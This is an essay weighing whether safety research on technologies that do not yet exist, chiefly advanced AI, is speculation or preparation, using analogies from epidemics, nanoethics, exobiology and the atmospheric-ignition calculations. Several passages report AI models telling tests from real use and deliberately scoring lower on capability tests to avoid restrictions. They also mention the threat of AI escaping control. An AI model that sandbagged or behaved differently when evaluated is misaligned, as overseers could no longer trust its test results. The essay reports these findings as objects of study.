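# Safety research on technologies that do not exist yet: speculation or preparation?

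## What it means to study something that does not exist yet

People do preparatory research before a technology or threat exists, in the hope that it will be useful once it does. Virologists do it when they design vaccines against viruses that have not yet infected anyone. Some computer scientists do it when they study how AI systems more capable than today's might cause harm. Such systems are a hypothetical technology, meaning one that nobody has built but that known science does not rule out. Critics call such work philosophy or guesswork, while defenders call it the kind of preparation that medicine and engineering have always needed. Much of the argument concerns AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

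In *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* (2021), the alignment researcher Adam Shimi imagined someone whose job is to cure a disease that has not appeared yet. This person has no patients to examine, no data to collect and no way to test a drug. Alignment looks even more hopeless, Shimi wrote, because the technology that would cause the problem does not exist yet either.

The imaginary doctor lacks feedback, which is information, received during the work, about whether a proposed solution works. A doctor with real patients gives a drug and sees whether the fever falls. Science and engineering both depend on this kind of feedback. A scientist makes a claim about the world and tests it, and an engineer builds the best version available, watches it fail and tries again. Shimi concludes that researchers can still use both methods, but only on something other than the thing they care about,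 and that they lose some of the guarantees that normally come with those methods.

That other thing is a stand-in, an existing thing that researchers study in place of one that does not exist. Dengue virus can be a stand-in for an unknown relative of dengue, and a present-day chatbot for a future AI system. The value of the work then depends on transfer, which is whether a finding about the stand-in also holds for the thing it stands for. If a drug cures mice but does nothing for people, the finding has failed to transfer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had not learned to look for coins, although anyone who had watched only the training levels would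 reasonably have concluded that it had.

### Three cases that the medical analogy runs together

Medicine prepares for both known and unidentified diseases, and the World Health Organization (WHO) includes both on a list it keeps to direct research money. WHO's *Prioritizing diseases for research and development in emergency contexts* names known illnesses such as Lassa fever and Nipah virus disease, chosen for their epidemic potential, for the lack of adequate countermeasures, or for both. The last entry is "Disease X", which has no patients. It represents the knowledge that a serious international epidemic could come from a pathogen that nobody yet knows to cause disease in humans. Future AI systems are a further step away, because neither the problem nor its source exists yet.

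| Case | Example | What researchers can observe | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem exists and the solution does not | Nipah virus disease | Patients, the virus, the effect of a trial drug | A proven cure |
| The problem does not exist yet | Disease X | Related viruses, the animals that carry them, the human immune system | The outbreak, its patients and the identity of the virus |
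| The technology that would cause the problem does not exist either | An AI system that escapes human control for good | Present-day AI models, in use and in laboratory tests | The system itself, and any harm from it |

The differences affect what a piece of evidence can support. If doctors found a cure for a disease that had been untreatable, that would be a success of research with feedback. Citing it in defence of alignment research shows that long, unpromising searches can pay off, but not that research can succeed when the thing it studies does not exist yet.

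Disease X is a closer comparison, though an easier case, because researchers can already study many of its relatives. For WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries reviewed the evidence on 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 families of viruses and one core group of bacteria. WHO (2022) explained the reason for studying whole families: research on flaviviruses in general, and not just Zika, improves the ability to respond to unforeseen strains and to animal viruses that jump to humans. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, supports the same strategy. The findings are not guaranteed to apply to a new virus, which might belong to a family that nobody had studied much. But biologists know a good deal about what members of a virus family have in common.

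Nobody has comparable knowledge of what present and future AI systems have in common. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities needed to escape control permanently, and that the evidence did not settle whether or how their behaviour would scale up to that danger. Their report also describes a problem that virologists do not face, because a virus cannot recognise an experiment and behave differently as a result. Models had increasingly begun to distinguish tests from real use, and in some experiments models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions.

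On the other hand, the AI stand-ins keep getting closer to the future systems they stand for. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the length of task AI agents can carry out on their own has doubled about every seven months, on average, since 2019. A 2021 study of a weak model and a 2026 study of a strong one are therefore different kinds of evidence about the same future system, even if their methods are identical. AI also differs from a virus in that people have to build it. They can build it differently, more slowly or not at all, so part of the purpose of studying it early is to influence what they build.

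### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma is a well-known problem with trying to influence a technology early. It is named after David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In its early stages a technology is easy to steer, but people do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify steering it. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

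*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the problems with air pollution or leaded petrol. Those problems are now obvious, but change is hard because other technologies have developed around the car and would have to change with it.

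Preparatory research tries to ease the dilemma by obtaining some of the knowledge while the technology is still easy to steer. Collingridge had little faith in prediction. He advised people to make decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and cheaply and undone at little expense. In effect, he wanted to rely on feedback instead of foresight. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, no one could have worked out the price of monitoring the air for car exhaust. Collingridge's remedy therefore still requires a little foresight.

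The objection looks sound, and Croy sensibly concludes from it that foresight comes in degrees. The effects of the electric car were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the petrol car in 1908, because by 1990 people had decades of experience with cars. Genus and Stirling similarly write that knowledge about a class of similar decisions may help to avoid big mistakes, even where knowledge of the particular technology is not yet available. This supports the use of stand-ins, and it makes the dilemma a matter of how much people can learn early about a given technology. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) goes further and questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power.

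AI policy has its own version of Collingridge's dilemma, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. In 1980, Collingridge worried that late correction would be expensive. The evidence dilemma also covers the damage that could occur during the wait.

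### What "merely philosophy" can mean

Speculation means proposing or working with a claim without yet having evidence that it is true. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives the example of American insurers, which under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act must estimate losses from kinds of terrorist attack that have never happened, such as an explosion that spreads radioactive material over a city. The example shows that people can speculate in an orderly way and act on the result, but not that the insurers' figures are accurate, since no such attack has occurred to check them against.

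The complaint that research on future AI is speculative, or "merely philosophy", can mean that nobody can test the research, that it comes too early to be useful, or that it takes effort away from present harms. Someone can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

The computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, the former British deputy prime minister Nick Clegg and the investor Marc Andreessen have each made part of the complaint. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a related one about the ethics of technology in general. Those who take the future risks seriously include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI risk writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The people who write overviews of the dispute are often participants in it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) sorts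 the sceptics into types and then suggests ways to reduce their scepticism. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews the literature on existential risk from AI, which in this debate mostly means the risk of human extinction, and concludes that the literature's speculative tendencies hinder the regulation of AI's actual harms.

One objection to studying a technology that does not exist yet is that nobody can test the claims. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs Andreessen's strict form of this objection, which is that claims without testable hypotheses are unfalsifiable speculation and fall outside science. Bareis and colleagues come close to the same conclusion about the 81 peer-reviewed papers they read. They say nobody can prove or disprove the futures described in those papers, only judge how plausible they are. Their conclusion is limited by their sample, because they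 searched two academic databases in September 2024 for papers mainly about existential risk, and a laboratory experiment on deception in a language model need not use that vocabulary.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) offer a more usable standard in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an attack on a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They ask that a theory about future systems also make predictions about earlier ones, though they say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. By that standard, the relevant evidence is a record of dated predictions, including those that failed, compared with what later systems did.

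In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) points out that alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something unacceptable, even under pressure. Engineers can load a wing until it breaks, but nobody can ethically test a system to failure when the failure might harm a whole civilisation. No finite set of tests covers everything that a general-purpose system might encounter, either. Aviation regulators can aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because they have base rates and well-understood failure modes. Navaie thinks alignment has neither, and so proposes no such number. Tests can therefore refute a safety method or a prediction about present models, but they cannot prove that a future system is safe.

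Work that nobody has independently tested may still be testable. In a pilot study, Navaie looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This is weak evidence, because one person coded only ten papers, and the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check runs from zero to 27.8%. But if the full study finds the same pattern, the problem would lie in the field's habits, which researchers could change now.

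Some critics say it is too early for this research, because a result can pass every test and still not apply to the machine that is eventually built. Andrew Ng and Robin Hanson have argued for waiting, and Yann LeCun has drawn a comparison with the turbojet. Judging this claim requires evidence about how soon the technology may arrive, how long preparation takes, and how often people have ended up using work that others did in advance. Historical cases help only if they include preparation that turned out to be useless, which leaves fewer traces than the successes. Whether the claim is right also depends on the date, so it may have been right about some piece of research in 2005 and wrong about the same piece in 2026.

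**It takes effort from present harms.** This claim is about opportunity cost, or what the same money, people or attention would have achieved elsewhere. A laboratory that spends a year on Disease X cannot spend that year on Lassa fever. WHO has a priority list because research resources are limited. In AI, the complaint is often about lawmaking. Bareis and colleagues cite a Californian bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, that addressed catastrophic harm from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Critics said such proposals pulled the American debate away from existing problems.

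*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this claim into premises. Talk of existential risk is supposed to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy discussion, allow companies to frame the debate around the future, and turn political leaders towards laws about later developments. These effects are then supposed to distract from the harms AI does today. On investment, the paper examines whether the effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it drew effort away from present problems. Investment in generative AI did rise, to $25.2 billion by the paper's figure, nearly eight times the 2022 level. But the paper finds no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the rise, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply, and more money could in principle pay for work on both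 present and future harms. One author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

Bareis and colleagues treat the loss to other problems as more or less automatic, because attention is limited and whatever goes to one future is taken from something else. That seems right for a parliament's calendar but less obviously right for research funding, since a donor who worries about extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic preparedness and never have considered work on biased algorithms. Budgets, hiring records and legislative agendas from before and after the warnings could help test the claim, although they show what people did and are only weak evidence of what they would have done instead.

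## Philosophical arguments about speculation

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann complained that studying the future takes ethical thought away from present harms, whereas people who make this kind of complaint are usually concerned about money or laws. He was writing about nanotechnology, the manipulation of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, which attracted ethicists well before most of its promised products existed. Many of them wrote about immortality, machines that read minds and people with redesigned bodies. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) argued that much of this writing relied on a misleading step in its reasoning.

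### Nordmann's "if and then"

Nordmann calls it "foreshortening" the conditional when an ethicist drops the "if" from a claim about a future technology. The ethicist first says that if a certain technology arrives, it will raise a certain moral problem, then treats the problem as one that people have to deal with now. Readers end up giving their attention to a future that nobody has shown to be likely.

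One of Nordmann's examples is ending ageing. He accepts that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. This is reasonable even if nobody ever conquers ageing, because it is not a prediction. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that research can bring immortality within some relevant period is complicit in murder. That conclusion applies to living people and current budgets, and it obliges everyone to support the research however slim its chances. The probability that the moral problem ever arises is the probability that the technology arrives, multiplied by the probability that it raises the problem once it has arrived. The ethicist argues for the second probability and assumes, without saying so, that the first is one.

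Nordmann does not quote anyone who made the argument in quite this form. The closest he comes is a remark by the life-extension advocate Aubrey de Grey, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. The example explains the mistake well, but it is therefore poor evidence of how common the mistake is.

According to the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–machine interfaces, paralysed patients could spell out words at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits a minute four years earlier, in 2002. The organisers wrote that at a similar rate of progress, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they had taken the idea of steady exponential growth from the computer industry, where it had held for decades, and applied it to a field with no such record. The arithmetic is also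 loose. Gaining another 38 bits a minute every four years would bring patients to only about 22 letters a minute by 2020, while a twentyfold increase every four years would take them past ordinary speech in about 2013.

Later research only partly supports Nordmann's scepticism about these interfaces. In 2023 two research groups reported implants that turned the attempted speech of people who could no longer talk into text, at dozens of words a minute. The implants picked up signals that would normally move the muscles of speech, which is far from reading thoughts, a distinction Nordmann had insisted on. But ethical work on the privacy of brain signals in 2007, though early, was probably worthwhile.

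Nordmann accepts some kinds of thinking about the future. He contrasts the enhancement literature with the debate about global warming, in which people first became convinced that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it. Their forecast did not depend on new capabilities or breakthroughs in basic science. He also distinguishes physical possibility (what the laws of nature allow) from technical possibility (what people can build). A hypothetical technology only has to be physically possible, so calling something a hypothetical technology does not by itself give anyone a reason to prepare for it.

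AI was one of Nordmann's targets. In 2006 Nick Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could well prove false, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating the two outcomes as equally probable because neither was certain, and called the prospect "incredible". He was right that uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive by a given date is not evidence that it will. But Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility, and that request looks modest after twenty years of progress in AI. AI would also now pass one of Nordmann's own tests for a reasonable extrapolation, which is whether it underwrites research that somebody is currently funding. The leaders of several large AI companies say openly that they are trying to build systems that match or exceed human abilities.

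### Ethical attention as a scarce resource

*Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) restated the complaint as one about how ethicists use their time. The editors of a book on nanoethics had suggested that it is better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared for a real one. Nordmann and Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology policy, replied that this ignores what else ethicists could have done with the same time. While ethicists discussed the privacy of thoughts, they mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. It can greatly benefit patients with Parkinson's disease, but it can also alter moods and even personalities.

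Nordmann and Rip also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to call for ethical discussion of it, since serious debate about a product makes the product seem more credible. Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to discuss the quality of the promises before debating the consequences. They also wanted less talk of nanotechnology as a single thing, because antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors raise different questions.

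Nordmann and Rip counted at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports on the ethics and social effects of nanotechnology within six years, but they did not show how much present work speculation had displaced. They named neglected topics without measuring how much attention each had received or what the writers would otherwise have worked on. Their main example, personality change from deep-brain stimulation, also needs some qualification, because claims about present problems can need checking against evidence too. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, Hansson agrees that personality change is a proper concern for ethicists, but reports that unwanted psychological changes seem to be rare in current uses of the treatment.

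The amount of ethical attention is not fixed. The Human Genome Project gave five per cent of its budget to ethical, legal and social questions, which paid for work that might not otherwise have happened. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, are mostly hostile to speculation but call genomic medicine a "beacon of hope". In 1999 Francis Collins, who then led the American genome institute, imagined doctors in 2010 routinely prescribing preventive drugs based on genetic tests. He was far too optimistic, but King and colleagues think the early ethical work was still beneficial because it allowed people to draw up suitable guidelines and legislation. Preparation can evidently be useful even when the predicted date is wrong.

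King and colleagues still regard how ethicists divide their attention as a matter of justice, since famine, exploitation and unequal health are happening now. They point out that ethicists who wrote about stem cells concentrated on the moral status of embryos and neglected consent and the exploitation of women. This supports the view that one topic can crowd out another, but the moral status of embryos was a current issue, since researchers were already destroying embryos to obtain the cells.

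### Preparing for unlikely disasters

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. As King and colleagues reconstruct her argument, some speculative futures may contain great harms or great goods, people ought to find out which, and doing so takes ethical judgement. If ethicists confine themselves to current problems, science develops without moral guidance and they can only deal with the damage afterwards. Roache added that preparing for a very unlikely event can be the best course if the event would be bad enough. Her examples include the lawsuit to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared would destroy the Earth, and the rescue of a child trapped in a cave, which people attempt even when it will probably fail.

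King and colleagues object that the lawsuit shows only that the plaintiffs took the danger seriously, not that they were right to. They change the cave example so that several children are trapped in different caves and there are too few rescuers, in which case it seems reasonable to start where the chances are best. They also say that Roache's example of a future problem, bacteria resistant to every antibiotic, grows out of a current one, because resistant infections already kill people. That weakens her example but not her point, since doctors who had looked only at present deaths would have underestimated the value of new antibiotics. King and colleagues themselves conclude that speculative possibilities have a legitimate place, provided that people weigh them against present needs.

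The more serious difficulty is that anyone can invent a terrible scenario. Suppose somebody assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to a disaster that would kill all eight billion people alive. The expected loss, which is the probability times the size of the loss, is eight lives. Somebody else, with no better evidence, assigns the same chance to a disaster that would also prevent ten million billion future people from being born. The expected loss is now about ten million lives. If funders ranked projects by expected loss, the money would go to whoever described the largest disaster.

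Decision theorists have found no easy way to handle tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that standard expected value reasoning can lead to what they call recklessness, a willingness to give up something very good for a minute chance of something vastly better. Ignoring any probability below some threshold would avoid this, but Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that the result then depends on how people describe the risk. With a threshold of one in five thousand, for example, a planner would take a one-in-a-thousand danger seriously but ignore the same danger after dividing it into ten separate dangers of one in ten thousand each. Such a threshold also makes people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one if both fall below it.

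Hansson would examine the evidence before doing the multiplication. He calls the inference from "this could lead to disaster" to "do not do this" a mere possibility argument, and observes that people can construct an unlimited number of these arguments about almost any decision, many of them supporting opposite conclusions. Without a mechanism or any difference in rates between vaccinated and unvaccinated children, the claim that a vaccine might cause autism is no better supported than the claim that it might protect against autism. In 1969, some people feared that "polywater", a supposed form of water, would convert all the ordinary water on Earth and end life. Its alleged properties were chemically implausible, and scientists soon showed that it did not exist. The collider argument also failed, because particles with as much energy or more strike the Earth from space all the time and have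 not destroyed it.

Roache's reply survives these objections only for scenarios that have a plausible mechanism and at least some evidence making them more credible than the opposite scenario. It is not enough that a scenario would be terrible. The case for preparing also depends on how far the work would reduce the probability or size of the loss, compared with what the same people could achieve elsewhere. Even a likely disaster gives nobody a reason to fund research on it if no one can name research that would help. For hard cases between polywater and antibiotic resistance, these conditions provide an order in which to ask the questions but do not settle whether to prepare.

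Armin Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, proposed a different solution in 2010. He argued that much of what critics had attacked as speculative nanoethics was better understood, and better pursued, as "explorative philosophy". He later stressed in *Explorative nanophilosophy* that ethical conclusions about technology depend on assumptions about the future, and that philosophers should examine what anyone knows about those assumptions. Philosophers exploring brain implants in this way might ask what would count as reading a thought and whether existing ideas of privacy would cover it, but they would not recommend legislation.

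Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, makes a related distinction in reply to Nordmann's later claim that responsible innovation does not need anticipation. Some people imagine futures to predict what will happen, while others do it to explore alternatives or to question the assumptions behind a promise. Urueña thinks Nordmann's concept of anticipation was too narrow to include the second group. This distinction answers the charge of false prediction. It is a weaker reply to the objection that speculation takes time from other work, since exploring alternatives does too.

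### Speculation inside science

Philosophers of science have tried to say when scientists may speculate. Peter Achinstein argues in *Scientific Speculation* (2019) that whether people are speculating depends on whether they know that there is evidence for the claim. *Speculation*, Schindler's review of the book, describes the three positions that Achinstein rejects. Newton officially held that scientists should not speculate at all, though he did so himself. William Whewell and Karl Popper allowed speculation if scientists then tested it. Paul Feyerabend, at least as Achinstein reads him, allowed it without limits.

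Achinstein complains that the middle position gives no guidance about when the tests have to happen. This matters greatly for preparatory research, where the decisive test may have to wait until someone builds the technology. He thinks the standards depend on the aims and knowledge of the person speculating. His favourite example is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. *What to Do If You Want to Defend a Theory You Cannot Prove* describes how Maxwell argued for molecules in *Nature* in 1875 without experimental proof of his fundamental claims, and said openly that he was using a different method. Later experiments proved him right about molecules. But Maxwell was just as sure of the ether, a substance supposed to fill space and carry light, which physicists have since abandoned. Careful speculation can be wrong, and people mostly remember the careful speculations that succeeded.

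Schindler finds Achinstein "disappointingly unclear" about what the pragmatic standards are, which seems fair. The definition also has the awkward consequence that someone who has never heard of the evidence for climate change would be speculating about it. Achinstein's work on evidence is more useful here. On a weak conception, a fact is evidence for a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis more probable. Achinstein prefers a stronger conception, on which the fact must make it more likely than not that an explanation connects the two. An experiment in which a present-day AI model deceives its users might raise the probability that a future system will do so from 5 to 10 per cent. That result would be evidence by the weak standard, but by the strong standard the claim about the future system would still be speculation. Some disputes about whether AI safety research is speculative may only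 be disagreements about which standard to use.

The philosopher Adrian Currie judges speculation by the research it makes possible. In his account, a hypothesis is speculative when its purpose is to be productive, for instance by opening a line of research, helping someone design an experiment, showing that a theory could be true or connecting separate bodies of knowledge. Suppose an extinct animal disappears from the fossil record just as grassland replaces forest. The guess that it could not live on grass may have little direct support, but it gives palaeontologists a reason to examine the animal's teeth. Finding the teeth of a grazer would be evidence against the guess.

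On this view, a critic can still fairly object when somebody presents a speculative hypothesis as an established result, or when the hypothesis only reinforces what people already believed. Currie thus offers more guidance than Achinstein. However, a speculation can easily look productive by generating conferences, journals and doctoral theses that cite one another but never reach anything observable, which is roughly what Nordmann thought had happened in nanoethics. Currie's standard therefore needs to count what people find out, which publications measure poorly.

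Scientists also study things that they know do not exist. In 1855 Maxwell worked out the mathematics of electric and magnetic fields using an imaginary incompressible fluid. Achinstein classes this as a kind of speculation in which truth is irrelevant. In *Speculation*, another review of the book, Haufe (2019) objects that Maxwell was not guessing at anything, and that asking for evidence of the fluid is like asking for evidence that Hamlet was of noble birth. Haufe seems right, and his objection helps to separate a model from a forecast. Scientists can model an imaginary thing without evidence that it exists, but they need evidence to claim that a real thing resembles the model.

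The philosopher Michael Weisberg has examined biological models of things that may not exist, such as a species with three sexes. To explain why there are normally two sexes, a biologist has to work out what would happen with three, even if there is no such species to observe. The model can show what follows from certain assumptions about mating and inheritance, and biologists can learn something about real animals from it. A model of a future AI system can likewise show what follows if the system has certain properties. It cannot show whether the system will have those properties, and so whether the results will transfer to it.

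### Exobiology, a science without a known object

In 1964 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson complained that exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, had yet to show that its subject matter existed. He thought the search was a gamble against very long odds. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, makes a similar complaint about nanoethics. The founders of bioethics, it argues, applied old methods to existing medical practices, whereas the founders of nanoethics had much less to work on.

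Exobiologists have since learned a good deal, partly from failed experiments. In 1976 NASA's two Viking landers tested the soil of Mars for life. In one experiment, the soil gave off gas when they added a nutrient solution, much as soil full of microbes does on Earth. Another instrument found no organic matter that scientists could confidently attribute to Mars, and most concluded that a chemical reaction had produced the gas. Soil from Earth was an imperfect guide because Martian soil contains reactive chemicals that can produce a false sign of life. Researchers learned that they must understand a place's non-biological chemistry before they can interpret a test for life there.

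In 1990 Carl Sagan and colleagues used the instruments of the Galileo spacecraft, as it flew past Earth on its way to Jupiter, to test whether they could detect life on a planet known to have it. They found abundant oxygen together with methane, a combination that is hard to explain without living things, and radio signals that looked artificial. The test showed that their methods could recognise one kind of inhabited planet, but not how well they would work on a planet whose life is unlike ours.

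The field, now usually called astrobiology, has also given engineers reasons to sterilise spacecraft and astronomers a list of gases to look for on the thousands of planets found around other stars. Exobiology has therefore done well by Currie's standard. But nobody has yet confirmed extraterrestrial life, so Simpson's sentence is still true, and someone who thinks that only finding life would justify the expense can still agree with him.

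### Borrowing methods from other fields

Adam Shimi, who imagined the doctor without patients, concludes from the lack of feedback that alignment researchers should collect ways of gaining knowledge wherever they can find them. Shimi's favourite source is theoretical computer science, the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time and memory they need.

One of Shimi's comparisons is with P versus NP, which is roughly the problem of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. After decades of failed attempts to settle the question, computer scientists began to study the failures. They proved that three families of technique cannot settle it on their own, and called these results barriers. When someone announces a proof, experts can check how it gets past the barriers and stop reading if it does not.

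Shimi thinks that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis plays the same role in alignment. The thesis is that an AI system's competence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. Bostrom used it against the common reassurance that a sufficiently intelligent system would realise what people really wanted and act on it. He replied that understanding a wish is different from caring about it. If the thesis is right, anyone who expects AI to turn out well has to give some reason besides its intelligence. The thesis has exceptions, since some goals may require a minimum of competence, but Shimi argues that they do not matter for this purpose.

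The orthogonality thesis is comparable to the barrier results in computer science, but it is less certain, because the barriers are theorems and the thesis is an argument that a philosopher could still overturn. A barrier to proving that P differs from NP does not prove that they are equal, and the orthogonality thesis likewise does not show that future AI systems will have bad goals. Developers might give them good goals through training, and the thesis does not address how difficult that would be. Its result is to remove one reason for confidence, the assumption that a system will have good goals because it is intelligent, and philosophers could reach that result without a future AI system to study.

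Arguments like these can make speculation more disciplined. Critics can ask researchers to make clear that their claims are conditional, to describe a mechanism, and to say which findings would change their minds. But researchers can meet all of these demands and still work for thirty years on a technology that never arrives. Philosophical argument alone cannot determine whether a given programme is worth that time, because the question is largely factual.

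## Theoretical results about machines and organisms not yet built

Scientists can sometimes establish facts about something before anyone has built it. Physicists in the 1940s calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. In 1994 a mathematician worked out how a quantum computer could break encryption that protects the internet, and in 2024 biologists predicted how a kind of bacterium that has never existed would behave. These researchers could do this because they already knew many of the laws that would apply.

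### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts how Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, calculated that the heat of an explosion might start runaway nuclear fusion in the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, considered the idea with others and concluded that it would not happen. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument as Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946, a year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. It is unclear whether the physicists had relied on exactly the same reasoning before the test.

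LA-602 compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose. When nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough they react and release energy, which heats the air around them and may cause more collisions. Meanwhile the hot electrons in the air give off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the air loses it. The report's "safety factor" is the ratio of the two:

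safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

Wherever the ratio is above one, the fire goes out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the most pessimistic value they could justify. They treated each nucleus as a target with an area of two barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres) and assumed that every hard enough collision caused a reaction. The closest comparable measurements, of neutrons striking nitrogen, peaked at about an eighth of a barn. The three physicists were similarly pessimistic about how much energy each reaction released.

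Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The summary concludes that a self-propagating chain of reactions was unlikely to start (Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes much of it). However, the margin was uncomfortably small in the worst case. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

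No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The fast particles from each reaction travel some distance before they give up their energy, so they would escape from a small pocket of hot air. By the report's calculations, the smallest dangerous pocket was a sphere about 57 metres in radius, and heating it would take roughly 20,000 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT). That is about a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. In a pocket that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

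Konopinski, Marvin and Teller nevertheless thought further work was highly desirable, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. Teller had written to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had carried the greater risk, because physicists were then extrapolating further from what they knew. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood repeated the analysis with better methods and again found that neither the air nor the oceans could burn. They calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

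The calculation set a limit that applied to any bomb, so nobody had to predict how a future bomb would work. The reaction rate was unknown, but this mattered little because the conclusion held even at the worst plausible value. Calculating a worst-case limit is probably the most reliable way to reason about something that does not exist yet, although it works only when the worst plausible case is still safe.

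### Castle Bravo

Eight years later, scientists at the same laboratory underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb. The United States carried out the test, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. The designers had predicted about five to six megatons, according to Brookings, but the bomb produced 15. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had not realised how much energy the more common one, lithium-7, would contribute. Fallout landed on inhabited atolls, where it gave about 665 people excessive doses of radiation. It also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

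*Castle Bravo*, a detailed history by Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), supports a more limited criticism of the theory behind the Bravo test than the claim, often made, that it failed badly. The designers' most probable yield was far too low, but the actual yield of 15 megatons was within the upper limit they had calculated at the request of the scientists running the test. The rules for protecting people used that upper limit. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, set the distances for aircraft using an even higher figure of his own, which may have saved lives.

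Kunkle and Ristvet also doubt that the unexpected yield caused the disaster on the islands. The size of a mushroom cloud does not depend strongly on the yield, so fallout would have reached the atolls even if the designers had predicted the yield correctly. A more important mistake was to assume that Bravo would behave like an earlier test, Mike, which had produced 10.4 megatons in 1952 and left puzzlingly little contamination nearby. The planners had evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll for Mike, but concluded from the result that they could run the 1954 tests without evacuations.

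The organisers of Mike had handled another uncertainty better. Some oceanographers feared that the explosion would cause an undersea landslide and a tsunami, and they could not rule it out from what they knew of natural landslides. Participants at a meeting in September 1952 judged the chance too small to justify major changes to the test. They still recommended precautions and a plan for warning populated areas, but the explosion caused no tsunami.

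Bravo's designers underestimated the bomb's yield by a factor of at least two and a half, more than the 1.6 safety margin in LA-602. An error of that size could have reversed LA-602's conclusion if the report had used best estimates, but it used deliberately pessimistic inputs. Even Bravo released less than a thousandth of the energy needed to heat the smallest dangerous pocket of air.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

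A calculated risk is only as reliable as the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they are giving the chance on the assumption that their argument is sound. Readers want to know the chance overall. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

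where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A.

Suppose the report's own figure, P(X|A), is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

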